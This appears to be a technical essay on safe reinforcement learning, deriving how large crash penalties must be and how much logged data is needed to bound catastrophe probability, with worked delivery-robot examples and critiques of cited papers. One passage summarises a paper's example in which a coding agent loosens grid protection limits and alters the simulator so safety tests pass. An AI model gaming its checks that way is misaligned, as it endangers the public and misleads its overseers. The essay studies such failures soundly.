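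Engineers often choose a penalty by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) describes earlier work on urban driving in which researchers varied the penalty for a collision, measured the collision rate and the time to reach the goal, and picked an acceptable compromise. Bouton and colleagues object that covering every situation that might cause unsafe behaviour would take an enormous number of simulations.

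Thomas, Luo and Ma calculate a sufficient penalty instead. They consider a car that is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. It has not hit anyone yet, but every available action leads to a collision, so they call its situation irrecoverable. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that a violation follows within H steps. After the violation, the car stays in the unsafe state forever and loses c points per step. If

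c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step, then an optimal policy always takes a safe action when one exists.

The proof compares the best case for a dangerous action with the worst case for a safe one. At best, the dangerous action earns r_max for H steps and then loses c on every later step, for a total of

[r_max·(1 − γ^H) − c·γ^H]/(1 − γ).

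At worst, the safe action leads to a reward of r_min at every step forever, for a discounted total of r_min/(1 − γ). The threshold comes from requiring the first total to be smaller than this one.

In their experiments, Thomas, Luo and Ma used γ = 0.99 and H = 10. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty c must then exceed about 0.106. The car incurs this penalty on every step from the violation onward, for a discounted total of about 10.6, which is just enough to cancel the 9.6 points it could earn in the ten steps before the violation. If the violation could come 500 steps after the dangerous action, the total would have to be about 15,100, even though the car could earn at most about 99 points before the violation.

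The published formula has a small error. The paper counts H from the irrecoverable situation, but the proof counts it from the dangerous action, which comes one step earlier. If the violation takes the full H steps, the exponent should be H + 1. For γ = 0.99 and H = 10, the correction raises the threshold only from 0.106 to 0.117, but for γ = 0.5, H = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, it raises the threshold from 1 to 3. In the second case, c = 2 is above the published threshold, yet a dangerous action can be worth 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 while a safe one may be worth 0.

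The resulting algorithm learns a model of the robot's movements, simulates a few steps ahead and keeps updating c from the rewards it has observed. On four simulated robots, its returns were comparable to those of several safe learning methods that don't use a model, and it had far fewer violations.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the environment is deterministic. If a dangerous action leads to a crash only with probability q, the expected penalty is q·L, so deterring the action takes a penalty 1/q times as large. The fast robot's road saves 1 point and leads to a crash in 0.1% of deliveries, so L must exceed 1,000 before an optimal policy takes the detour. If the road led to a crash in 0.01% of deliveries, L would have to exceed 10,000.

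*ROSARL* allows for chance. It considers undiscounted tasks that end either in a safe state or in an unsafe one, and proposes what it calls the Minmax penalty. Let T be the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish, from any state. Let κ be the smallest difference that switching between policies can make to the probability of a safe finish, where each pair of policies counts at the state in which their probabilities differ most. The paper calls T the diameter of the environment and κ its controllability. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then lie below both r_min and

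−(r_max − r_min)·T/κ.

If the range of rewards includes 0, the reasoning is simple. By taking more risk, a policy can gain at most (r_max − r_min)·T along the way. In the state where the two policies differ most, the riskier one raises the probability of an unsafe finish by at least κ. A penalty above the ratio of the two therefore costs more than the risk can gain. (The definition of κ needs a small repair. As written, it gives κ = 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, so the minimum should only include pairs that differ in safety.)

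In the chain walk without randomness, rewards run from −1 to 0, T = 2 and κ = 1, so the formula gives −2, the same as the direct calculation. Adding noise to the agent's moves lowers κ. It is 0.2 at a noise level of 0.4 and zero at 0.5, because at 0.5 the choice of action no longer affects the probability of a safe finish.

The 2023 paper also claims in Theorem 1 that this threshold is exact, meaning that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task rewards are. That is false. Suppose the agent makes a single choice, to finish safely or to crash, and the task rewards lie between 0 and 1. Then T = 1 and κ = 1, so the formula requires a crash reward below −1. But if a crash earns −0.5, the safe finish is optimal, because it never earns less than 0. The paper's chain-walk results also contradict the claim, because at noise levels near 0.5, a milder penalty that leaves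 out T still produced safe optimal policies.

A 2024 workshop poster for *ROSARL* corrects this. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest penalty that makes optimal policies safe regardless of the task rewards, and uses T and κ only to bound it from below and above. The poster also gives a theorem that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

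In practice, the agent uses a shortcut and sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far for any state. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep this rule in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* and point out that it works with any base learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

The 2023 experiments show why the size of the penalty matters. In one, an agent on a grid earned 1 for reaching a goal, lost 0.1 per step and had to avoid a square of lava. A quarter of the time, a random action replaced the one it had chosen. The researchers varied the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5. Small penalties led to unsafe policies that ended episodes early, and large ones slowed learning. The penalty the agent estimated itself balanced safety and learning speed well. With more randomness, the agent learned a larger penalty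 and took longer, safer routes. It still failed more often, because it started next to the lava and could slip into it.

A harder test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. A robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode with a reward of −1. An ordinary learning algorithm achieved high returns but collided fairly often. So did two algorithms designed to keep a separate safety cost below a limit, even with the limit set to 0. Their episodes were short, which suggests they had learned to take risky paths to collect reward quickly. With the learned penalty, the ordinary algorithm had a far lower failure rate and still learned to reach the goal, though its returns were lower.

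These results are encouraging for the method, but they don't give a bound on p, because the theorems cover only optimal policies and the trained robots had no certified return gap.

### Why near-optimal policies need a margin

A penalty just large enough to make the optimal policy safe may be too small for a learned policy with a gap of ε, because a policy with a slightly lower expected return than the optimum can be much more dangerous.

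Write J_L(π) for the expected return of policy π when the penalty is L. Let π_s be a policy with the lowest catastrophe probability of all, and suppose that it is optimal when the penalty is L0. Raising the penalty from L0 to L lowers each policy's expected return by (L − L0) times its catastrophe probability. Hence

J_L(π_s) − J_L(π) = [J_L0(π_s) − J_L0(π)] + (L − L0)·[p(π) − p(π_s)].

The first bracket cannot be negative, because π_s is optimal at penalty L0. If the learned policy's gap to π_s is at most ε at penalty L, and L is greater than L0, it follows that

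p(π) ≤ p(π_s) + ε/(L − L0).

Unlike the general inequality, this bound has no term for extra task return. The margin above L0 takes care of it.

Suppose the detour is perfectly safe and returns 9. The direct road earns 10 before penalties and leads to a crash in 0.25% of deliveries. The two roads tie when 10 − 0.0025·L = 9, so L0 = 400. With L = 1,000 and ε = 1, the bound is 1/600, or about 0.17%.

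A robot that takes the direct road on two deliveries out of three reaches this limit exactly. The direct road returns 7.5 on average at L = 1,000, 1.5 less than the detour, so the robot's gap is two thirds of 1.5, or 1. Its crash probability is two thirds of 0.25%, or about 0.17%. Dividing ε by the full penalty would give 0.1%, which is too low.

The bound weakens quickly as L approaches L0. At L = 500 it is 1%. At L = 400 there is no bound, and a robot that always takes the direct road has a gap of zero. The slow and fast robots from the beginning are in the same position, because their two roads tie at a penalty of exactly 1,000. Raising L to 10,000 lowers the bound to about 0.01%, if the learner can still achieve ε = 1. That is demanding, because a larger penalty widens the range of returns and takes more data to learn from.

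Some tasks have no L0. Suppose the robot can choose any speed, and a speed that saves x points, with x between 0 and 1, leads to a crash with probability 0.0025·x². The safest choice is x = 0, but a small increase from there saves time and adds almost no risk. For any penalty L above 200, the optimal choice is x = 200/L. A penalty of 1,000 gives x = 0.2 and a crash probability of 0.01%. Larger penalties lower the optimal speed but never bring it to zero. The *ROSARL* formula has the same problem, because κ is zero when policies can differ in safety by arbitrarily small amounts.

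We can still use the general inequality in such a case. If no policy gains more than 1 point of task return over the slowest one, then p is at most (ε + 1)/L. With ε = 1 and L = 1,000, this bound is 0.2%.

### When the reward omits the disaster

Suppose the reward depends on whether the parcel arrives and whether the robot is damaged, but not on whether the robot knocks over a cyclist. If the parcel arrives and the robot is undamaged, the return is 10 even if the robot knocked over a cyclist. A robot that knocks over a cyclist on every such trip has a gap of zero against the careful operator. For this disaster ℓ = 0, so there is no bound, and more data or optimization can't produce one.

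We also can't obtain the bound by assuming that the reward function is nearly correct on average. If an accurate reward function would subtract L for hitting a cyclist, the faulty one overstates the robot's expected return by L times the probability of hitting one. We would already have to know that this probability is small to know that the error is small.

So far, this only shows that a policy with a perfect score can be dangerous. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable agent with such a score usually will be. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, and the agent has a proxy that approximates it. The agent knows the environment and chooses a policy that exactly maximizes the expected proxy reward, so its gap on the proxy is zero.

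They define a catastrophe as average performance below a threshold, rather than as the yes-or-no event behind p. The threshold lies somewhere between two levels of performance. The first is the best average that a policy can achieve when chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's preferences. For a humanoid robot, this might mean falling over and lying there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the performance of a capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's preferences, which they expect to be much worse.

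Their first theorem states how much the proxy must convey about the true reward function for the agent to stay above that threshold. The information, measured in bits, must be at least

(1/α) · KL(v, u).

Here α is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The safety threshold is v, and u is the average performance under the best unrelated reward function plus half its standard deviation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(v, u) measures how different two coin flips with success probabilities v and u are. More information is therefore required when particular outcomes are harder to bring about or when good outcomes are rarer.

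The theorem depends on strong assumptions:

- The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad tells the agent nothing about similar ones.
- The true rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about the environment, and the proxy carries no information about the environment beyond what the true rewards carry.
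- True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and average performance under the best unrelated reward function is not negative.

The first assumption is the least realistic, since hitting one cyclist is about as bad as hitting another. A second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into classes, with the same reward within a class and independent rewards across classes. The value of α then refers to bringing about any outcome in a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not help much, because in a deterministic environment similar outcomes may be either all attainable or all out of reach.

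That argument seems weaker for broad classes. A competent delivery robot can almost always bring about some outcome where the parcel arrives and nobody gets hurt. If one class covers all those outcomes, α is close to 1 and no longer multiplies the information required. The theorem is more worrying for tasks where nobody can describe the good outcomes so simply.

Whether the required information is prohibitive depends on the values assumed. With v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and α = one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, which fits in a 300-kilobyte file. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger amount for a coding agent because they suppose that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer must provide for millions or billions of outcomes. The argument that catastrophe is unavoidable depends on these figures, which are only illustrations.

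Their electricity grid example does not need the theorem. A coding agent maintains the software that runs the grid, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces outages, and modifies the simulator so the tests still pass. These changes increase both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

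A designer who foresaw this could add a penalty for loosening the limits, just as the robot's designer could add one for hitting cyclists. With a large enough penalty, the earlier bounds would apply to that event. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually fix a particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

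In their model, a smaller gap on the proxy can even make things worse, because an agent chosen without any information is safe, while one that maximizes the proxy perfectly may not be. They prove that even if the proxy may carry only a few bits of information, some proxy, optimized to some limited degree, improves on the uninformed policy's true performance, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good. Developers already limit optimization, for example by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early. If the proxy gap is certified to be nearly zero, the agent has been optimized past the point where such limits protect anyone.

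## How much data does a small catastrophe probability require?

Suppose the reward function does subtract the full penalty for every crash. The bound on p is then only as tight as the bound on the return gap, and the gap a program can guarantee depends on how many deliveries its logs contain. For rare disasters, the required number can be impractically large unless some feature of the task makes learning easier.

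### The standard rate

Consider a task with S possible situations and episodes of H steps, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. From n logged episodes, a pessimistic algorithm can learn a policy whose gap to the optimal policy is at most about

ε = √(H³·S·C*/n).

Here C* is the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, with frequencies compared separately at each step. The formula leaves out a constant and some logarithmic factors, one of which depends on δ. *On Gap-dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cui and Du, 2022) credits the result to Tengyang Xie and colleagues (2021) and Gen Li and colleagues (2022).

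The program has to learn about each situation separately, which accounts for S. If C* is 20, the program may need 20 times as many episodes to see some crucial turn as often as it would in logs of optimal driving. Returns run from 0 to H, which contributes H². The remaining H is there because the theorem allows the same situation to behave differently at each step. The exponent on H also depends on the form of the pessimistic penalty. Yin and Wang (2021) show in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* that a penalty based only on the number of records gives H⁴, while one that also uses the observed variance gives H³.

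A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better in general. For any algorithm, there is a task with the given H, S and C*, and a way of collecting the logs, for which the gap stays above ε if there are fewer than about H³SC*/ε² episodes. Many tasks are easier than this, but without further assumptions, halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many episodes.

To apply the rate to the robot, rewrite it as H·√(HSC*/n). The first H is the width of the range of returns. Let K = √(HSC*) stand for the rest. If the task return can vary by B and a crash subtracts L, the range has width B + L, which suggests

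ε = (B + L)·K/√n.

This is a simplified formula, not a theorem. It assumes that the gap grows in proportion to the range of the whole return and that K doesn't depend on the penalty. Yin and Wang give a bound of this kind for tasks whose total reward is at most 1, though their K depends on how well the logs cover every reachable situation and action.

### Why a larger penalty stops helping

If the comparator never crashes and the learned policy has no extra task return, then p ≤ ε/L. Substituting the formula for ε gives

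p ≤ (1 + B/L)·K/√n.

The bound improves as the penalty L grows, but it never falls below K/√n. With B = 10, it is 2K/√n for L = 10, 1.01K/√n for L = 1,000 and 1.001K/√n for L = 10,000. Once the penalty is much larger than the task return, increasing it further helps little, because the provable gap in expected return grows almost in proportion to the penalty we divide it by.

For example, raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 while keeping ε at 1 would require about 98 times as many logged deliveries. A larger penalty is still useful because it reduces the part of the bound that comes from extra task return, which more data cannot reduce.

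Suppose H = 10, S = 10 and C* = 2, so that K² = 200. This task is tiny compared with one on real streets. If we ignore the small factor 1 + B/L, the standard rate requires K²/p² episodes for a target p. Some theorems give a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead, and they would require K²/p episodes if the same K² applied.

| Target for p | Episodes at the 1/√n rate | Episodes at a 1/n rate |
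|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2 million | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 million | 200,000 |
| 0.01% | 20 billion | 2 million |
| 1 in a million | 200 trillion | 200 million |

A depot that logs 1,000 deliveries a day would need about 550 years to reach the 0.1% target at the standard rate, or 200 days at the faster rate. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the requirement grows as p shrinks but shouldn't be used to plan a dataset.

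### Rare accidents make returns noisy

Learning by trial and error has a related problem. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider a car that learns to overtake. An episode with an accident returns −r, and every other episode returns between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car overtakes and whether it succeeds.

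Accidents with probability p and penalty r lower the expected return by only p·r. To matter, r must therefore be at least of order 1/p, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend a value far above that. In their example, p is one in a billion, so r would have to be far more than a billion.

A penalty of this size makes the returns very noisy. The variance of the return is at least

p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²,

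which is about p·r² when accidents are rare and r is large compared with 1/p. The fast robot gives a smaller illustration. Its crashes lower its expected return by only 1 point per delivery, but the standard deviation of its return is about 32 points.

The size of the penalty doesn't affect how many episodes it takes to measure the accident cost to a given relative accuracy. Over n episodes with accident probability p and penalty r, the average accident cost has an expected value of p·r and a standard deviation of about r·√(p/n). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(p·n), which doesn't depend on r. Measuring the fast robot's crash cost to within 10% takes about 100,000 deliveries, whether the penalty is 1,000 or a million. A larger penalty does make it harder to learn about everything else, because the noise from accidents obscures the small differences between a smooth manoeuvre and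 a clumsy one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are mainly concerned with its effect on policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy after each batch of episodes and converge slowly when returns are noisy.

They add that the first accident comes after about 1/p episodes on average, and conclude that any algorithm that optimizes expected return needs at least that many episodes. That seems right for a program that can discover a danger only by having accidents. It is too strong as a general rule, because a program could learn of the danger sooner from near misses or a physical model of braking, and one that copies a safe driver may avoid the danger without discovering it.

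Still, 1/p is a useful reference point, equal to 1,000 episodes for a target of 0.1%. The 1/n rate multiplies this by K², and the standard rate multiplies it by 1,000K². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give up on making the return enforce safety. In their design, the learned part of the policy chooses goals such as speed and lane, and a planner with fixed safety constraints chooses the path.

### Faster rates when the comparator's costs are small

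The standard rate allows for the largest possible sampling error, but the error is much smaller for rare events such as crashes. If an event happens with probability p, its frequency in n records typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). With 200,000 records, the typical error is about 0.11 percentage points for an event that happens half the time, but only 0.007 points for one that happens in 0.1% of cases. An algorithm that exploits this smaller error can learn much faster from logs of mostly safe driving.

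To state the result, replace returns with costs between 0 and 1. A flawless delivery costs 0, a crash costs 1, and each point lost to delay costs 0.001. Let V be the comparator's expected cost. A small-cost bound has the form

gap ≤ √(V·K²/n) + K²/n,

again without constants. If V is 0, only the 1/n term remains. For an operator who never crashes but loses half a point per delivery to delays, V = 0.0005. With K² = 200 and 200,000 episodes, the gap is then about 0.0017, compared with 0.032 at the standard rate.

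A larger penalty helps more here than before because it makes ordinary delays smaller relative to a crash. With a penalty of 10,000, the same half point amounts to only 0.00005, and the gap falls to about 0.0012. Above 10,000, the K²/n term dominates and a larger penalty makes little difference.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved the first small-cost bound for offline learning. Their program learns the probability of every possible total cost, although it then uses only the mean to choose a policy. This looks like a detour, but an inequality explains why it helps. If f and g are two distributions of costs between 0 and 1, their means satisfy

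|mean(f) − mean(g)| ≤ √((mean(f) + mean(g))·D),

where D measures how different the distributions are. Suppose the true cost is always 0, so mean(g) = 0. Then mean(f)² ≤ mean(f)·D, so the estimated mean is at most D. If the program chooses the distribution that makes the logged costs most likely, D shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and so does the error in the mean.

The offline algorithm adds pessimism to this. For each candidate policy, it keeps every cost distribution that explains the logs nearly as well as the best one, and takes the highest mean among them. It then chooses the policy for which this cautious figure is lowest. (The published pseudocode selects the highest figure, which must be a misprint, since the aim is to minimize cost.)

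The logs need to cover only the comparator, which can be any candidate policy, but the candidate distributions must satisfy a condition called completeness. This means that adding the current step's cost to any candidate distribution for the costs from the next step onward must produce another candidate distribution. The method is also impractical in general for tasks with many steps, because there is no known efficient way to search all the distributions that fit.

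Wang, Zhou and colleagues state their constants, which makes it possible to see how much the simplified formulas hide. For a comparator with no cost, their gap is at most

30·H²·C·β/n,

where C is the comparator's coverage coefficient and β is the logarithm of H/δ times the number of candidate policies times the number of candidate cost models. With H = 10, C = 2, δ = 5% and about 2.4 million combinations of policy and cost model, β is about 20. A gap of 0.001 then takes 120 million episodes instead of 200,000. For a comparator with V = 1, the same theorem would require more than 300 billion, so the advantage of the faster rate is real, but its absolute numbers are still far from practical.

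#### Changing the loss function

A program can also get the faster rate by measuring its prediction errors with log loss instead of the usual squared loss. Squared loss is the square of the difference between the predicted and observed cost. For a predicted crash probability ŷ, log loss is −ln(ŷ) if the crash happens and −ln(1 − ŷ) if it doesn't.

*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) presents an example by Foster and Krishnamurthy in which squared loss fails. In a version for the robot, the log covers 10,000 trips and records the costs of both going ahead and waiting on each trip. Nearly every trip passes a common crossing, where going ahead leads to a crash once in 80,000 trips and waiting always has a cost of 0.00125. One trip in 10,000 instead passes a strange crossing, where going ahead leads to a crash half the time and waiting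 has a cost of 0.5.

The program chooses between two models. The correct model has all these averages right. The wrong model estimates the cost of going ahead as 0.0025 at the common crossing, which is 200 times too high, and as 0 at the strange one. Suppose that the logs contain the strange crossing once, that going ahead was safe there that time, and that nobody crashed at the common crossing. The total losses for predicting the cost of going ahead are then as follows.

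| | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared loss | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log loss | 0.8 | 25 |

Under squared loss, the single record from the strange crossing outweighs almost 10,000 small errors at the common one. The program therefore adopts the wrong model, waits at the common crossing on every trip, and has about 20 times the expected cost of the best policy. Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that squared loss leads to this mistake in at least a tenth of datasets. With log loss, the program picks the correct model because log loss heavily penalizes the difference between 0.0025 and nearly 0 when it recurs on thousands of trips.

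Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use log loss in fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates estimates of action values from the logs. They point out that log loss and squared loss give identical results if the program estimates every situation separately, since both then reproduce the observed averages. The choice matters when one model must cover many situations and cannot fit them all equally well. Their method is computationally efficient if the underlying regression problems can be solved efficiently, and in their experiments it needed fewer samples than squared loss on tasks where the best policy reliably reached the goal.

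However, the theorem requires broader data because the method isn't pessimistic. The logs must cover what every policy could do, including reckless driving that a real operator would avoid. The candidate functions must include the optimal action values and satisfy a version of the completeness condition. The theorem uses discounted costs, and its 1/n term contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴. For γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 million, so the bound is informative only for enormous datasets.

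#### Small variance instead of small cost

A comparator can have a substantial expected cost and still be easy to learn from. Suppose the careful operator takes a route that always costs exactly 0.4. The small-cost bound helps little here, but the operator's costs have no variance. Wang, Kallus and Sun show that learning whole cost distributions pessimistically replaces V in the first term with the variance of the comparator's total cost, which is never larger than V. Fitting only the average costs with log loss cannot achieve this. As before, the logs only have to cover the comparator.

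Yin and Wang derive a related bound from the variance at each step. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when neither the rewards nor the robot's movements involve chance. One trial of an action then reveals its immediate consequences. Rare crashes usually involve chance, so this result is less useful for them.

### Faster rates when wrong actions are clearly worse

Another way to learn faster is to rely on large differences between actions. Recall that an action's shortfall is the expected return lost by taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Let Δ be the smallest positive shortfall of any action in any situation. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, Wang, Cui and Du prove that about

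H⁴·S·C*/(ε·Δ)

episodes are enough for a gap of ε against the optimal policy. The logs have to cover an optimal policy, as in the standard theorem, and the algorithm doesn't have to know Δ. Their lower bound has H² instead of H⁴, so the dependence on ε and Δ cannot improve in general.

On the cost scale from 0 to 1, the number of episodes becomes H·K²/(ε·Δ). An action that adds 10 percentage points to the crash probability and saves no time has a shortfall of about 0.1. If every wrong action were at least this bad, reaching a gap of 0.001 would take about 20 million episodes in the example with K² = 200, a tenth of the standard requirement. If some wrong action adds only 1 in 10,000 to the crash probability, the formula gives 20 billion episodes, more than the standard requirement.

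Harmless choices can make the bound useless too. Two equally safe streets that differ by a tenth of a point in travel time also have a shortfall of 0.0001 between them. Since Δ is the minimum over all actions, one such pair anywhere in town is enough, even if every dangerous action is obviously dangerous.

With better coverage, the program can find an optimal policy exactly. Wang, Cui and Du assume that every choice an optimal policy would make at a given step appears in the logs with probability at least P. About H³/(P·Δ²) episodes are then enough. The proof only requires lower estimates that are accurate to within Δ for these choices. If a* is an optimal action, a is a wrong one, Q* is the true value and Q⁻ is the lower estimate, then

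Q⁻(a*) > Q*(a*) − Δ ≥ Q*(a) ≥ Q⁻(a),

so the program never prefers the wrong action. On the cost scale, with H = 10, P = 1% and Δ = 0.1, this takes about 100,000 episodes. With Δ = 0.0001, it takes 100 billion.

Coverage in proportion to the optimal policy isn't enough for this result. If the optimal policy meets a junction in one delivery out of a million, and the logs contain it equally rarely, C* can be 1 while P is at most one in a million. The program may then never learn to handle the junction. The expected loss is small because the junction is rare, but the learned policy isn't optimal.

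Rashidinejad and colleagues obtain a 1/n rate from a property of the logs instead of the task. If the logs come almost entirely from the optimal policy, the program can do well by copying the most common action in each situation. Their theorem for tasks with many steps requires C* to be within about 1/n of 1, which allows roughly one record from other behaviour in the dataset. For tasks with a single decision, the rate changes gradually as C* rises above 1, and the gap is about √(S(C* − 1)/n) + S/n. With ten situations, 200,000 records and 1% of the data from other behaviour, the gap is about 0.0008.

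### Disasters missing from the logs

All these theorems assume a known range for rewards or costs, and for rare disasters the guarantee depends on that assumption.

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut, which returns 10 but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that subtracts 50,000. Its true expected return is 10 − 5 = 5. The alternative is a safe detour that always returns 8. The logs contain 1,000 trips on each route. The probability that none of the 1,000 shortcut trips ended in disaster is

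0.9999^1000 ≈ 90%.

In nine datasets out of ten, the shortcut therefore averages exactly 10, with an observed variance of zero. Most of the others contain one disaster, which lowers the average to −40 and makes the risk look ten times as high as it is.

A well-designed pessimistic algorithm accounts for events missing from its data. The penalty that Yin and Wang subtract has two parts. One depends on the observed variance and is zero here. The other is a constant times a logarithm times R/N, where R is the assumed range of returns and N is the number of records. If N records contain no disaster, the probability of one is unlikely to be more than a few times 1/N, so disasters are unlikely to lower the average return by more than a few times R/N. The second part of the penalty covers this possible loss, as long as the assumed range includes the return from a disaster.

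Now suppose the logs contain only returns of 8 and 10, so the engineers set R by assuming that returns always lie between 0 and 10. For a single choice between two routes and δ = 5%, Yin and Wang's constants give a penalty of about 0.5 for each route. The lower estimate is 9.5 for the shortcut and 7.5 for the detour, so the robot takes the shortcut. The theorem would limit the robot's loss against the detour to about 0.5, but the true loss is 3. The guarantee should fail in at most 5% of datasets, but it fails in 90% of them because the assumed range is wrong.

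With the correct range of 50,000, the penalty is about 2,600 for each route. The guarantee is now valid, but it only limits the loss to about 2,600 points. The robot still takes the shortcut, because both routes have the same number of records and neither has a recorded disaster. The correct range would change the decision if the detour had many more records. With a million recorded trips, the detour's penalty falls to about 2.6 and its lower estimate is 5.4, while the shortcut's lower estimate is about −2,570, so the robot takes the detour.

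Pessimism can therefore protect the robot from a disaster that isn't in the logs, but only if the designer specifies how large the loss could be. The designer still has to do this when the method learns whole cost distributions. Scaling costs to lie between 0 and 1 requires an assumption about the worst possible cost, and the candidate distributions must include the true one, in which a loss absent from the logs has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

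## What if the comparator itself takes risks?

A small return gap can only show that the robot does about as well as the comparator, even with ample logs and a penalty that reflects the full harm. If the comparator sometimes crashes, the bound on p has to allow for those crashes too.

### How the comparator's risk carries over

The general inequality was

p(π) ≤ p(π_c) + [ε + J0(π) − J0(π_c)]/L.

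If both policies have the same task return, it becomes

p(π) ≤ p(π_c) + ε/L.

Suppose the operator crashes in 2% of deliveries and the penalty is 1,000. A gap of 1 then gives a bound of 2.1%, and a gap of 0.01 gives 2.001%. At the standard rate, reaching the smaller gap takes 10,000 times as much data but hardly lowers the bound. The robot may be safer than the operator, but a small gap isn't evidence of that. The shielded policy's own risk enters Wagener and colleagues' theorem in the same way.

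The bound is higher if the learned policy also earns more before penalties. Suppose the penalty is only 100 and the reward includes a bonus for speed. The operator earns 10 per delivery and crashes in 2% of them, for an expected return of 10 − 100 × 0.02 = 8. The learned policy drives faster, earns 12 and crashes in 4%, for an expected return of 12 − 100 × 0.04 = 8. The gap is zero even though the learned policy crashes twice as often. The inequality gives a bound of 2% + 2/100 = 4%, which equals the learned policy's crash rate.

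With a penalty of 100, each extra point of task return offsets one more percentage point of crash risk. With a penalty of 1,000, the same two policies would return −10 and −28, so any guarantee with ε below 18 would rule out the faster one. The operator would still crash in 2% of deliveries.

### Where the comparator's risk comes from

The logs may contain only risky driving. If every operator takes a certain junction at full speed, the logs don't show what happens when a robot slows down there. The coverage coefficient of a slower policy is then infinite, and a pessimistic program avoids slowing down because nobody has tried it. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) describes this problem for data from experts who make systematic errors and explore little. Learning an optimal policy from such data may be impossible without risking a policy that does worse than the experts.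 The paper's method departs from the experts' behaviour only where it has strong evidence of an improvement, so elsewhere it keeps their errors. Adding logs would help only if they included slower driving.

Even with unlimited data, an optimal comparator takes risks that raise its expected return. A manoeuvre that adds q to the crash probability does this if it gains more than qL points. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) imagines a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave, with a catastrophe just past the closest safe one. For the delivery robot with L = 1,000, a manoeuvre that adds 0.01% to the crash probability raises the expected return if it gains more than 0.1 points. Twenty such manoeuvres in one delivery, at 0.15 points each, gain 3 points and add about 0.2% to the crash probability.

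If an optimal policy earns at most G points more task return than some policy that never crashes, then by the general inequality with ε = 0, the optimal policy's crash probability is at most G/L, which is 0.3% for G = 3.

Some crashes happen whatever the robot does, for example when a speeding car mounts the pavement. If this happens in 0.01% of deliveries under every policy, it lowers every expected return equally and cancels out of the gap. A small gap can then limit only the risk above 0.01%.

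Whether a crash is avoidable depends on how early one could have acted. Lipton and colleagues trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a second model that warned of danger. In the unsuccessful runs, the warnings came only in the last five moves before a failure, too late to prevent it, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole. A robot may likewise be unable to dodge the speeding car but could have stayed in the depot during rush hour. If no available policy avoids the risk, only a change to the task can reduce it.

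### What safe policy improvement promises

A natural comparator is the policy already in use. The goal of safe policy improvement is to use that policy's logs to learn a new policy that performs at least as well. In this literature, "safe" usually refers to the expected return.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) motivates the definition with doctors who treat a sometimes fatal disease. On this definition, they can call a new treatment policy safe exactly when they have a high-confidence guarantee that it does no worse than their present one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a minimum expected return, and an algorithm is safe if the probability that it proposes a policy with a lower expected return is at most δ. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016)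 defines a safe policy as one whose true expected return is no worse than the baseline's.

Later papers allow a small loss ζ. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use this version, as does *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025). If π_b is the baseline policy that collected the logs, the promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

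J(π_b) − J(π) ≤ ζ.

This is a return gap with the baseline as the comparator and ζ in place of ε. As before, the baseline's crashes and any extra task return therefore loosen the bound on p.

With a penalty of 100, the robot that earns 12 and crashes in 4% of deliveries therefore counts as safe relative to the operator who earns 10 and crashes in 2%, even if ζ = 0.

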